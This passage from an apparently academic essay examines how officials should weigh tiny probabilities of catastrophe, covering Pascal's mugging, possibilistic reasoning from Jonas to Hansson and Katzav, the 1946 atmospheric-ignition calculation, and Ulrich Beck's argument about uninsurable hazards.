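If large enough stakes can outweigh small probabilities, it seems almost anyone could exploit a person who maximizes expected value. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for $10 and promises to use secret powers to save a million lives in return. Suppose his victim values a life at $10 million and thinks there is a 1 in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth. The expected value of paying him is then $10. If she hesitates, he can promise a billion lives instead. He has given her no evidence, but the expected value of paying him is now $10,000.

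One reply is that her estimate should fall as his promise grows, because an offer of a billion lives is less believable than an offer of a million. This works if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise rises. As with Weitzman's tail, it is hard to show that the probability must fall that fast. She would also need to be nearly certain that any rate she chose was not too steep.

Ord and colleagues also addressed the worry that their formula would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They replied that no known mechanism connects the pencil to such a disaster, so not dropping it is just as likely to end the world, and the two possibilities cancel. The mugger's victim could similarly suppose that paying him is as likely to end a million lives as to save them. But the cancellation has to be nearly exact. If she thinks his promise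 makes the good outcome even slightly more likely than the bad one, a large enough promise will still give paying the higher expected value. Scientists can describe a mechanism by which colliders or climate change might cause a catastrophe, so there is no reason to expect the possibilities to cancel in those cases.

Another proposal is to cap the value of outcomes. Weitzman's floor under consumption sets such a cap on losses. But near the cap, additional lives count for almost nothing, so someone who accepts it might be nearly indifferent between a disaster that kills 1 billion people and one that kills 8 billion.

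The simplest proposal is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. People do something like this every day. Kent compares the bound of 2 in 100 million for RHIC with an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year, which few Americans worry about. But a threshold has several drawbacks as a rule for public decisions:

- It depends on how one divides up time. The RHIC bound was 2 in a billion for one year and 2 in 100 million for the ten-year program. A threshold of 1 in 100 million would allow the collider if officials judged it a year at a time and forbid it if they judged the program as a whole.
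- It depends on how one describes the danger. If four different accidents could each destroy a city with a chance of 0.9 in a million, a threshold of one in a million removes every one of them, although together they have a chance of 3.6 in a million.
- It can hide deaths that are almost certain to happen. A pollutant that gives each of 8 billion people an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying will kill about 8,000 of them.
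- It makes a tiny change in the evidence enormously important. Just above the threshold, an official might spend billions to prevent a disaster, and just below it she should not spend a cent.

She could avoid the second and third problems by applying the threshold to the combined chance of any serious harm. But if she combines enough dangers, their total chance will exceed almost any threshold, and she will have to count all of them again. Weitzman raised a related objection to cutoffs in climate economics. He argued that economists have no good grounds for setting small, imprecise probabilities to exactly zero.

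*Big Bang, Low Bar* sets Pascal's mugging aside in the case of AI because the probabilities that people claim for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. Asteroids are a harder case for anyone who wants to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The chance that a very large one will hit the Earth in a given year is between one in a billion and one in 100 million, and governments pay astronomers to look for them. A threshold of one in a million a year would let the mugger's victim keep his $10, but it would also end the search for these asteroids, even though astronomers, unlike the mugger, have evidence for their figure.

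## Reasoning from what is possible rather than what is probable

An official deciding about a new technology may have no estimate of the chance of catastrophe like the one astronomers have for asteroid impacts. Some philosophers and sociologists think she should then ask whether a catastrophe could happen at all, rather than how likely it is.

### What possibilistic reasoning is

Possibilistic reasoning acts on what could happen, whatever its probability. In its plainest form, the argument runs:

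1. Doing A could lead to outcome B.
2. B is so bad that nobody should take any chance of it.
3. So nobody should do A.

The conclusion is the same whether the chance of B is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million. Evidence about likelihood can refute the first premise only by showing that A cannot lead to B.

A possibilist need not be a pessimist, since she may be fairly sure that things will go well and still refuse the gamble. The $10 billion precaution discussed earlier is worth its cost if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 0.02 percent. Suppose experts put the chance at 1 percent and then discover that it is one in a million. Someone who had simply overestimated the danger will stop paying for the precaution, and so will an analyst who multiplies the probability by the loss. The possibilist will keep paying because the catastrophe can still happen.

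An analyst who multiplies probability by loss might also keep paying Pascal's mugger if the threatened loss were large enough. Raising the stakes has no effect on a possibilist once an outcome is bad enough to satisfy the second premise, but a mugger can exploit the first premise just by describing something that could happen.

### Jonas and Clarke

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave the best-known defense of this reasoning in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). His rule was that where the future of humanity is at stake, a bad prognosis should outweigh a good one. He argued that evolution moves in small steps and can survive its mistakes, but modern technology moves in large ones. He also argued that technologies gather momentum, so people who were free to take the first step may be unable to stop later. Finally, he thought that people have the right to gamble with what is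 theirs, and to some extent with what belongs to others, but not with the existence of humanity.

Only the last reason, the ban on staking humanity, is truly possibilistic, because it does not depend on the odds. Similarly, a trustee may not bet a child's whole inheritance, even if the bet is very likely to win, because the money isn't hers. The other two are reasons for thinking that large mistakes are likely or hard to reverse, and an expected-value analyst could accept both and adjust her estimates.

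Jonas allowed leaders to risk a great deal to save a nation from ruin, but not to make it richer, and he did not let them risk humanity for either purpose. This rule works as long as one option carries no risk of extinction. If going ahead and holding back could each end in extinction, the rule forbids both and cannot be used to choose between them.

Lee Clarke, an American sociologist of disasters, argued more modestly in *Worst Cases* (2006) that people should use possibilistic thinking alongside probabilistic thinking. He complained that "if we imagine the future in terms of probabilities, then risks look safe" (quoted by the sociologist Frank Furedi in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*). Clarke had in mind nuclear accidents and global warming, which can harm people far away, and he concluded that societies should prepare for events that would overwhelm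 them.

An engineer may correctly tell the mayor of a town below a dam that the dam has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year. The mayor cannot work out from that figure how long the water would take to reach the school or whether the only road out would flood. She learns these things by supposing that the dam has failed and working out what happens next. This use of possibilistic thinking is hard to object to, because she can identify the consequences this way without settling how much to spend on them. When she has to choose between evacuation buses for the dam and smoke alarms for the hospital, she will want to know which disaster is more likely.

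### When a scenario counts as a serious possibility

If possibility alone is to justify action, someone has to determine what is possible. The philosopher Gregor Betz has worked on this mainly for climate science, where models omit or simplify so much that he doubts their results can support probabilities. In his account, a scenario is possible if it is consistent with background knowledge. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls a scenario "verified" when someone has shown that it is consistent and "falsified" when someone has shown that it is not. Verifying a scenario doesn't mean showing that it will happen.

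Many scenarios have been neither shown to be possible nor ruled out. A sea level rise of 100 meters by 2100 is ruled out, because all the ice on land would not supply enough water. A rise of 70 centimeters under high emissions is well within what scientists consider possible. A much larger rise from the rapid collapse of tall ice cliffs in Antarctica is harder to classify, because the evidence that cliffs would collapse this way is limited and conflicting.

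A policymaker who considers only verified scenarios may leave out the real worst case, but if she considers every scenario that nobody has falsified, she will have to plan for many that could never happen. Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, proposed that scientists report what kind of possibility a scenario is instead of just calling it possible. The policymaker can then decide how to treat scenarios that have been neither verified nor falsified. Betz also warned that some things people consider impossible will turn out to be possible, so a plan should leave room for surprises.

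The philosopher Joel Katzav argues in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* that Betz's standard is too demanding. Nobody can check a climate prediction against everything scientists know, because even the largest studies use only part of the relevant evidence. But the usual alternative, which counts anything people cannot rule out as possible, is too lax. Katzav's example is a six-year-old who wonders whether the child next door hacked his offline game of Minecraft while the computer was switched off. Nothing the boy knows rules this out, but only because he knows so little about computers.

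By Katzav's own standard, a scenario is possible if nobody knows it to be false and it fits knowledge that is at least roughly right about the circumstances and mechanisms involved. He applies this standard to the claim that carbon dioxide emissions will delay the next ice age. Simple models predicted this in the 1970s and 1980s, but he thinks they were too crude to show that a delay was possible. Later models that represented the main parts of the climate system also produced a delay, and he argues that scientists were then right to take it seriously.

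The standard works less well for a technology that nobody has built. When people understand a mechanism poorly, few dangers will qualify as possible, and those that do may qualify only after the technology is in use. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defends basing choices on the worst case under certain conditions, similarly requires the outcomes considered to be realistic.

### Furedi's criticism

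Furedi thinks that the move from probability to possibility has done serious damage. He argues that someone who asks what could possibly go wrong will always get the answer "everything", and that people then start to treat what could happen as likely. If they also believe that the danger is too great to wait for evidence, they will act on speculation and treat their ignorance as a reason to act.

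Furedi's main example is the Iraq war. When asked in 2002 about evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that absence of evidence was not evidence of absence. President George W. Bush said that the United States could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. Furedi compares this with a paper published by Greenpeace, which criticized regulators for treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence that there was none. He points out that precaution does not always make people cautious, and in this case it helped to justify an invasion.

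Rumsfeld's maxim is only partly true. If inspectors search thoroughly for weapons and find none, that is some evidence that there are none. Anyone who treats every failed search as a sign of how well the enemy hides things has made her belief impossible to correct. But a possibilist doesn't have to make this mistake, and the case for war also included a mistake about probability. Vice President Dick Cheney put the probability far too high when he told an audience in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

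Furedi's other example is the millennium bug, a fault in programs that stored years as two digits and might therefore confuse 2000 with 1900. Consultants, preachers and economists predicted disasters including famine and social collapse, and companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem. Furedi treats the spending as the cost of worst-case thinking. However, the fault was real and programmers fixed much of it, so one would expect a quiet New Year whether the danger had been exaggerated or the repairs had worked. Comparing countries that spent heavily with countries that did not would help to separate the two explanations, but Furedi doesn't do this.

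### The one percent doctrine

The journalist Ron Suskind attributes a more precise rule to Cheney in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In November 2001, American officials were discussing Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. According to Suskind, Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if they certainly were.

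Treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty is not possibilistic reasoning, despite its reputation, because 1 percent is a probability. A possibilist would respond in the same way to a chance of 0.01 percent. The rule also departs from expected-value reasoning. Suppose a nuclear attack would cost $2 trillion and a response costing $100 billion would certainly prevent it. At a 1 percent chance of attack, the expected loss is $20 billion, so the response costs five times what it is worth. If officials treat the attack as certain, the expected loss becomes $2 trillion and the response appears to be worth 20 times its cost. In general, a government that treats a 1 percent chance as a certainty will be willing to pay up to 100 times what a response is worth.

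Nevertheless, the rule is sensible when a response takes little effort. The government sent CIA director George Tenet to Pakistan to press its president about the scientists. A 1 percent chance of a nuclear attack is enough to justify a flight to Islamabad, and so is a much lower chance. The rule causes trouble when officials use it to decide whether to go to war.

An invasion meant to keep weapons away from terrorists might itself have at least a 1 percent chance of putting weapons in their hands, for instance if looters reached the defeated army's stores before the invaders did. Under Cheney's rule, officials would have to treat that outcome as certain too, so they would have to both invade and not invade to prevent the same catastrophe.

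### Hansson's tests

Cheney's rule at least excludes dangers with a probability below 1 percent. Without any cutoff, the difficulty is much worse, because almost any act could lead to disaster, and so could any precaution against it. A ban on a new vaccine technology might prevent an accident that starts a pandemic, or it might leave the world without a vaccine when a pandemic starts naturally.

*Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) uses the term "mere possibility argument" for an inference from what an act could lead to. Its examples come from the debate over nanotechnology. Critics argued that nobody should develop the technology because it could produce devices for controlling people's minds, and enthusiasts replied that it should be developed because it could produce devices for clearing blocked arteries. The two arguments have the same form, so anyone who accepts one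 on its form alone must accept the other.

Hansson accepts some arguments of this kind. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it might be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should obviously put it down. An expected-value analyst would agree, because the visitor gains practically nothing by pulling the trigger, so even a minute chance of a bullet is too much. Cases are harder when the precaution also means giving up something valuable. Hansson's example is research on tiny devices that would carry drugs to a diseased organ. They might prove toxic after years of use, but they might also cure people whom doctors cannot otherwise help.

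Hansson offers two tests for such cases. In the test of alternative effects, one looks for an opposite result of the same act. If that result is at least as plausible and as important as the feared one, the original argument fails. For example, someone might oppose insect-sized flying robots because armies could use them to attack. But governments could also use them to gather intelligence, and if better intelligence makes war less likely, the robots might prevent attacks. A critic could reply that terrorists would use them too, and a defender that the robots would help to find terrorists. Hansson leaves the dispute open, but the test is still useful because both sides have to state what they assume about war and intelligence.

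The test of alternative causes is whether the feared result is just as plausible without the act. Some people objected that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Hansson replies that almost any useful technology might do that, including whatever researchers would work on instead, so the objection gives no particular reason to avoid nanotechnology. Some promised benefits fail the same test. Nanotechnology might provide cheap desalination, but so might biotechnology, and nobody had a credible design for either. The objection that an act might cause a quarrel that ends in a war also fails, since doing nothing might cause one too.

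In *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, Hansson (2011) later made the tests part of a longer procedure. In it, people first search for possibilities that point in different directions, and scientists then refute or refine as many as they can. The possibilities that survive both tests deserve more attention if they are new, have no clear limits in space or time, or would disturb a complex system. Finally, people look for a course of action they could defend afterward, however things turn out.

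Someone who wants to dismiss a warning can find the first test too easy to pass. Hansson counts an opposite result as "not less plausible" if nobody can tell which result is more plausible. People often can't tell with a very new technology, so a promoter who can imagine a large enough benefit can cancel almost any warning. The test's result then depends heavily on what counts as equally important. Jonas would say that no benefit is as important as avoiding extinction, so only another way of avoiding extinction could cancel a warning of it.

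### Whether plausibility is probability under another name

Both of Hansson's tests compare how plausible two results are, and other writers want a minimum level of plausibility before anyone acts. A critic may suspect that "plausible" just means "probable enough". Hansson saw the danger of letting probabilities in "through the backdoor", and replied that his clause is meant only to stop people from using mere possibilities when they have better information.

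There is a formal theory of possibility that does not use probabilities. As Katzav sets it out, each outcome gets a number from 0, for impossible, to 1, for fully possible, and at least one outcome must get a 1. The numbers do not have to add up to 1. The possibility that either of two outcomes happens is the larger of their numbers:

Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B))

An outcome is necessary to the extent that its opposite is impossible:

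N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

Suppose an official thinks that a technology could easily be harmless or cause local damage, and gives each outcome a possibility of 1. She is unsure whether a catastrophe is possible and gives it 0.3. The possibility of some harm is then 1, the larger of 1 and 0.3. The necessity of harm is 0, because it is fully possible that the technology is harmless. Someone who knows nothing about two opposite outcomes can give both a possibility of 1, whereas their probabilities would have to add up to 1.

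*Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) compares a statistician who gives even odds on a coin after 100 tosses with a pundit who gives even odds on a match between two obscure teams that have never met. Their probabilities are identical, but only the statistician has evidence for hers. A forecaster might want a forecast to show this difference.

Because the rule takes the larger number instead of adding, agreement between sources does not raise a possibility that is already at its maximum. Katzav thinks this is an advantage in climate science, where models often agree because they share the same simplifications. The drawback is that if a technology could fail in a thousand independent ways, each with a possibility of 0.3, the possibility that at least one happens is still 0.3. Many separate dangers should worry people more than a single danger does, and only a method that adds in some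 way can reflect that.

Some researchers read these numbers as upper limits on probability. Katzav criticizes a study of sea levels by Le Cozannet and colleagues (2017) for doing this. Climate scientists had judged that, with high emissions, the sea was at least 66 percent likely to rise 0.52 to 0.98 meters by 2100. The study therefore gave that range a possibility of 1 and values outside it a possibility of at most 0.34. But a 34 percent chance is a real possibility to anyone planning a sea wall. Katzav argues that lowering the number would not solve the problem, because events with a 1 or 2 percent chance do happen, and people sometimes need to prepare for them.

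Katzav contrasts two kinds of unlikely event. Supervolcanoes have erupted before, so scientists know that an eruption by 2100 is possible and can give it a low probability. They do not yet know whether collapsing ice cliffs could raise the sea substantially by then. Giving both events the same low probability would hide this difference, and a probability threshold that excluded one would also exclude the other. Katzav would count the eruption as fully possible and the rise in sea level from collapsing ice cliffs as only partly possible. His measure of plausibility differs from probability because it concerns whether people understand how something could happen, and they can understand this well even for a very rare event.

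In *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models*, the paper Katzav is answering, Corey Dethier argues that people who refuse to use probabilities give up too much. On this view, a distribution fitted to imperfect models at least gives some information about extreme outcomes, and a simplified model may still be the best one available. Katzav answers that an error shared by the models can make the extremes misleading. In models from about 2010, for example, a major Atlantic current collapsed only when researchers added about ten times the best estimates of the fresh water that had caused past collapses.

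Hansson's comparisons are closer to probability than Katzav's. Calling one effect of a technology more plausible than its opposite means that the evidence supports it more strongly, which Keynes would have called a judgment of probability. This judgment doesn't include a number, so nobody can multiply it by the size of a loss. An official can use it to discard a warning that has no more support than its opposite, but to decide whether a warning with slightly more support justifies spending $10 billion, she needs at least a rough number or a rule, such as Jonas's, that ignores cost.

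### Whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere

Physicists planning the first atomic bomb faced such a possibility in 1942. Very hot nuclei can collide hard enough to fuse and release energy. If the explosion fused nitrogen nuclei in the air, and the energy they released heated the surrounding air enough to fuse more, the reaction might spread around the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton's later recollection of his reaction: "It would be the ultimate catastrophe." He thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take the chance.

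Compton's answer shows how much Hansson's first test depends on the importance of the outcomes. Stopping the project could also have led to disaster, since Germany might have built a bomb first, and in 1942 that seemed much more plausible than a burning atmosphere. But Compton did not think a German victory was as bad as the end of humanity, so the risk of a German victory could not offset the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

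Bomb scientists did calculations before the first test in July 1945, but the fullest account is a Los Alamos report from August 1946, by three Manhattan Project scientists. It is unclear how closely their reasoning matched the earlier work. They compared how fast burning air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it:

1. They concentrated on collisions between nitrogen nuclei, the most dangerous reaction among the common gases in air, and also checked reactions with hydrogen from steam.
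2. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react. The scientists therefore assumed that practically every close collision would cause a reaction and that each reaction would release a large amount of energy.
3. They assumed that all of this energy would stay where the reaction produced it and heat the air there.
4. Against this gain they set the main loss. Fast electrons give off radiation as they pass nuclei, and the radiation escapes because air is transparent to it.
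5. They divided the loss by the gain at each temperature and called the result the safety factor. The fire could sustain itself only if the factor fell below 1.

The factor fell as the temperature rose, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, so even on these generous assumptions the air would lose 60 percent more energy than it gained. To start a fire at that temperature, a bomb would also have to heat a ball of air about 57 meters in radius, because fast particles would fly out of anything smaller. A fission bomb would use up on the order of a million kilograms of fuel doing this, and the 1945 test bomb had used up about one. In a region that large, the escaping radiation would collide with hot electrons and carry off still more energy.

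In their summary, which Inside Science reprints, the scientists concluded that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". A few lines later, they described a chain reaction in air as impossible. They were more guarded at the end of the report, where they called it unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread but left open a remote possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way. They recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

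If its assumptions are right, the calculation supports the conclusion that igniting the air is impossible, not just unlikely. A safety factor of 1.6 means that the fire goes out every time, however many bombs people explode. Compton's reported figure of three in a million is a probability, so the risk would grow with each explosion. If each explosion had that chance of igniting the air, the roughly 500 nuclear tests that governments have carried out in the atmosphere would together have had about a 0.15 percent chance of ending the world.

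The remaining doubt in 1946 was about the assumptions. The physicists had exaggerated the reaction rate to guard against errors in it, but this could not guard against a process they had not thought of, like the lithium reactions in the Castle Bravo test eight years later. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, an official would have needed Ord and colleagues' correction for the chance that the argument was flawed, whereas a possibilist would have asked whether anyone could describe another way for the air to burn that was consistent with known physics.

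In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, calculated what it would take for a nuclear explosion to spread through the air or the oceans. They found that neither could sustain such an explosion under any circumstances. The oceans would burn only if they contained about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they do now and someone set them off with a bomb of 20 million megatons.

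## Beck on hazards that cannot be insured

An official who cannot check a safety calculation herself might ask whether an insurance company would risk its money on it. In *Risk Society*, published in German in 1986, the sociologist Ulrich Beck (1992) argued that industry now creates dangers no private insurer will cover, and that governments still manage them with methods suited to factory accidents.

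### How insurance makes danger manageable

In the nineteenth century, when a machine crushed a worker's arm, the factory owner could say that the worker had been careless. Insurance settled many such disputes because employers paid into a fund that compensated injured workers, and nobody had to prove who was at fault. *Revisiting Risk Society* (Culver, Egner and colleagues, 2011), for which the researchers met Beck, quotes him calling insurance "the key answer" to these conflicts.

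An insurer needs many similar cases that do not all go wrong at once. Suppose that 100,000 households each own a house worth $200,000, and that each house has a 1 in 500 chance of burning down in a given year. The expected loss is $400 a house, so the insurer charges $400 plus something for costs and profit. It expects 200 fires. If the fires are independent, the number will vary from year to year with a standard deviation of

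√(100,000 × 0.002 × 0.998) ≈ 14

so it will nearly always be between 160 and 240. An insurer with only 100 houses is much less safe, because two fires in one year would cost ten times what it had charged its customers for the risk.

The insurer also needs some basis for the figure of 1 in 500, usually a record of past fires. Finally, money has to be able to make up for the loss, at least roughly. A payout lets an owner rebuild a house, and people buy life insurance because it can support their families after they die.

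### Beck's argument

Beck came back to the subject in a lecture at the London School of Economics, *Living in the world risk society* (2006). Put together, the book and the lecture give roughly this argument:

1. People accept industrial dangers because institutions can calculate the harm and pay for it.
2. Institutions can do this only if the harm stays within a certain place, period and group of victims, if somebody can estimate how often it will happen, and if money can make up for it.
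3. Nuclear accidents, climate change and other serious modern hazards do not meet these conditions.
4. The usual calculation therefore does not apply to them.
5. Authorities use it anyway, which makes the hazards look acceptable.
6. Whether to accept such hazards is therefore a political decision, and experts on risk have no special authority to make it.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and Beck's first reason for it is that the harm spreads. Norway and Sweden had few polluting industries of their own, but their forests were dying from other countries' pollution. A nuclear accident can injure people who are born years later and far away. In a financial crisis, the chain of causes is so long that nobody can reliably say who harmed whom.

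His second reason is that nobody can calculate the harm. Beck's vocabulary is confusing because he uses "risk" to mean almost the opposite of what Knight meant. In The Hedgehog Review's interview *What is "risk society" and how did it emerge?*, he explains that he means "manufactured uncertainties", which people create through new technology and cannot quantify. He cites Knight and Keynes in support, but he does not distinguish Knightian uncertainty from ignorance.

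The third reason is that some harms cannot be compensated. If the climate has changed irreversibly or terrorists already have weapons of mass destruction, it is too late to compensate anyone. Beck wrote that the probability of an accident "is too large when one accident means annihilation". This reasoning is possibilistic and close to Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity. In the lecture, Beck added that people cannot learn about such technologies by trial and error, since they cannot permit just a little nuclear energy or a little genetically modified food. That seems too strong, since farmers can grow a modified crop in a test field, although pollen may escape from it.

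For the fifth premise, Beck quotes a report by a German council of environmental experts, which concluded that the population's exposure to lead was not dangerous "on average". He points out that if two men have two apples and one man eats both, they have eaten one each on average. He also objects that the report considered pollutants one at a time. People swallow and breathe them together, so doses that are insignificant separately may add up to a significant one. Both are reasonable objections to careless calculation, but they don't count against calculation itself, because a better analyst could measure exposure in different groups and test mixtures.

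Beck also claimed that an accident cannot strictly refute a forecast of safety, because the forecast gives only a probability. An accident can still be very strong evidence against it. Suppose the official gives equal credence to two estimates of the yearly chance of an accident, one in a million and one in 1,000. If an accident happens in the first year, the second estimate becomes 1,000 times as credible as the first. In *Against Beck* (2006), the philosophers Scott Campbell and Greg Currie accuse Beck of distorting the use of probability in risk analysis, and here they have a point.

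### The CFC case

Beck's main example of ignorance is CFCs, gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists developed them in the late 1920s to replace poisonous or flammable coolants. In 1974, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Nobody in 1930 could have estimated the probability of this damage, because nobody had thought of it.

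In 2006, Beck said that the extra ultraviolet radiation would set off a chain of effects ending in climate change. In a later version of the lecture, *Living in and coping with world risk society* (2011), he corrected the result to an increase in cancer. CFCs do warm the climate, but mainly by trapping heat themselves.

The case of CFCs supports Beck's view that science creates new unknowns along with new products, but it also counts against using insurance as a test of danger. Insurers can refuse to cover only the dangers they suspect, and Beck worried most about those that nobody suspects yet. An insurer in 1930 would willingly have covered a maker of CFCs, since CFCs seemed safer than the gases they replaced. Asbestos companies did have liability insurance for decades, and the resulting claims helped bring Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, close to collapse in the 1990s.

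### Organized irresponsibility

The victim of a car crash usually knows whom to sue. Beck describes a woman in a Munich suburb nursing her three-month-old son at a time when German mothers' milk often contained pesticides. Farmers sprayed the pesticides, but they were under pressure from European farm policy to produce as much as possible. The chemical companies had licenses from the authorities, who relied on scientists, and neither the authorities nor the scientists farmed the land. "Everyone is cause *and* effect", Beck wrote, and so nobody counts as the cause.

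In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, Beck uses the term "organized irresponsibility" for a situation in which scientists, companies and politicians all have recognized responsibilities, but none of them has to answer for the danger they produce together.

Liability insurance is little help in such cases, because an insurer pays only when its customer is legally liable. If victims can never prove which company harmed them, every company can buy cheap insurance however much harm it does. A low premium may therefore be as misleading about the size of a hazard as an insurer's refusal to cover it.

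Courts have found ways around part of the problem. In 1980, California's supreme court heard the case of a woman whose mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that can cause cancer in the daughters of women who use it. The daughter couldn't tell which manufacturer had made her mother's pills, so the court allowed her to sue several of them, each for damages in proportion to its market share. Organized irresponsibility therefore depends on particular laws, which judges and legislators can change, though this is much harder when the companies and the victims are in different countries.

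### What Beck recommends

Beck wanted people who bear the consequences of a dangerous decision to have a say in it, even if they live abroad. He also wanted states to bind themselves together in a dense network of agreements, since none can deal with a global hazard alone. They were to ally with citizens' movements instead of global business. He called this policy cosmopolitan realpolitik and gave it the slogan "cooperate or fail", because he thought states would serve their own interests best by cooperating.

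CFCs are the best evidence for this advice. In 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to cut production, and the ozone layer is now recovering. But CFCs had substitutes, and governments came to agree about the danger. In her contribution to *Revisiting Risk Society*, the geographer Heike Egner asks who would decide what counts as failing when governments disagree. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany turned firmly against nuclear power, while France and Sweden were much less strict.

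Beck did not say how to choose once everyone has had a say. He observed that invading Iraq and not invading it both rested on ignorance, because terrorists might have obtained weapons if nobody had acted, but he did not resolve the dilemma. He thought politicians would tend to overreact, since doing too little hurts them more politically than doing too much. But he gave no way to recognize an overreaction, and near the end of the lecture he admitted, "I know that I, too, simply do not know."

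### Whether insurers really refuse

Risks that nobody can calculate or insure are central to Beck's theory (Sørensen, *Ulrich Beck*, 2018). Beck gave the example of nuclear plants, which he described as "not privately insured or insurable".

This claim is wrong as it stands. American insurers have covered nuclear plants since 1957, when they pooled their money to offer $60 million per reactor. That was far less than the worst case would require, since a government study published that year estimated that a very bad accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Manufacturers told Congress they would not build reactors if they might have to pay such sums. In the Price-Anderson Act, Congress added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the total of $560 million, 8 percent of the damage in the study's worst case. Private cover is now $500 million per site, and after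 a serious accident the owners of all American reactors would have to contribute, bringing the total to about $16 billion. Congress would decide how to handle any damage beyond that.

Japan set no cap on the operator's liability, but it required the operator of the Fukushima plant to arrange cover for only 120 billion yen. Compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times that amount. The company survived only with government support. Beck was therefore right that private insurers have never agreed to bear the worst case.

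Insurers had little experience of reactors in 1957, but that is no longer the reason reactors are hard to insure. Commercial reactors have now run for a combined total of about 20,000 years, and five have melted down, in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which is one meltdown for every 4,000 years of operation. The figure is rough, because designs differ and a single tsunami caused three of the five, but insurers have worked with rougher estimates. The size of the possible loss is a greater obstacle.

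Terrorism fits Beck's argument better, because there is no stable record of attacks from which to estimate their probability. Aradau and van Munster (2007), in *Governing terrorism through risk*, report Beck's view that no private company would bear the cost of catastrophes like the attacks of September 2001. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, paid most of the insured losses from those attacks, and many then stopped covering terrorism. An official of the government's audit office told Congress that insurers had concluded that "terrorism is not an insurable risk at this time". In 2002, Congress passed an act committing the government to pay a large part of the losses from any future attack.

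Aradau and van Munster emphasize that the act was meant to be temporary, to give private companies time to develop their own cover, and that private companies were still major insurers of terrorism. They cite Philip Bougen, who found that private companies insure both terrorism and other catastrophes. But Congress has kept renewing the program, in 2019 extending it until the end of 2027, so the private market has not replaced it. *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism* (Ericson and Doyle, 2004) reports findings that contradict much of what Beck says about insurability, but it also describes a fragile industry whose reactions to uncertainty can suddenly leave some people without cover.

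Before the attacks, American insurers generally included terrorism in commercial policies without charging extra, even though they did not know the probability of a major attack then either. They stopped offering cover because they had seen how large the loss could be and could no longer pass it on to reinsurers.

### Pricing a catastrophe without a long record

Insurers had a similar shock in 1992, when Hurricane Andrew hit Florida and bankrupted about a dozen of them. Past claims had been a poor guide to such a storm, so insurers turned to computer models. In *Enacting Catastrophe* (2008), the anthropologist Stephen Collier traces the method to Cold War planners, who used maps to estimate the damage an atomic bomb would do to an American city. A modern modeler simulates thousands of possible hurricanes, runs each one across a map of insured buildings, estimates the damage to each building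 from its construction, and adds up the losses.

Insurers also began to pass some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Suppose investors deposit $100 million and receive $6 million a year on top of ordinary interest, but the insurer keeps the deposit if a hurricane of a certain strength strikes. The modeled chance of such a hurricane is 2 percent a year, so the investors' expected loss is $2 million, and the other $4 million compensates them for the risk of losing the whole deposit and for the chance that the model is wrong. The investors don't need the model to be exactly right, because the bond has a positive expected value for them as long as the true chance is below 6 percent, their breakeven probability.

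Insurance can therefore work with a rough range, which is a serious problem for Beck's second condition. Insurance works less well for terrorism. The terrorism models that modeling firms produced soon after 2001 can estimate the damage from a truck bomb at a given address, but the modelers rely heavily on experts' judgment to estimate the chance that anyone will set off the bomb.

The bonds are also small compared with the losses from the worst catastrophes. In 2017, the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to raise money for poor countries if a pandemic struck. The program paid out about $196 million in 2020, when Covid-19 was costing the world trillions of dollars.

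### What a refusal to insure shows

Suppose the same 100,000 houses all stand on one floodplain, and a single flood, with a chance of exactly 1 in 500 a year, would destroy them all. The expected loss is still $400 a house, but in the year of the flood the insurer would have to pay $20 billion. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, they must receive $1 billion a year, or $10,000 a house. Hardly anyone would pay 25 times the expected loss, so the flood is practically uninsurable even though everyone knows its probability.

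An insurer's refusal is therefore poor evidence that a probability is unknown, and the free terrorism cover before 2001 shows that a willing insurer may not know the probability either. Someone who wanted to keep Beck's test could ask instead whether any insurer would sell a smaller policy, such as one that pays at most $1 million. One claim on that policy cannot bankrupt the insurer, so if no insurer will sell it at any price, the size of the loss is not the reason. Insurers may not know the chance of a loss, but they may also suspect that the customer knows more than they do or will become careless once covered. By this stricter test, nuclear power has been insurable since 1957.

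Nobody could insure against human extinction, even if scientists knew its probability precisely, because no one would be left to pay or collect. For the very worst catastrophes, the impossibility of compensation is the strongest part of Beck's case, and it doesn't depend on his claim that such risks cannot be calculated.

### The objection that governments manage these hazards anyway

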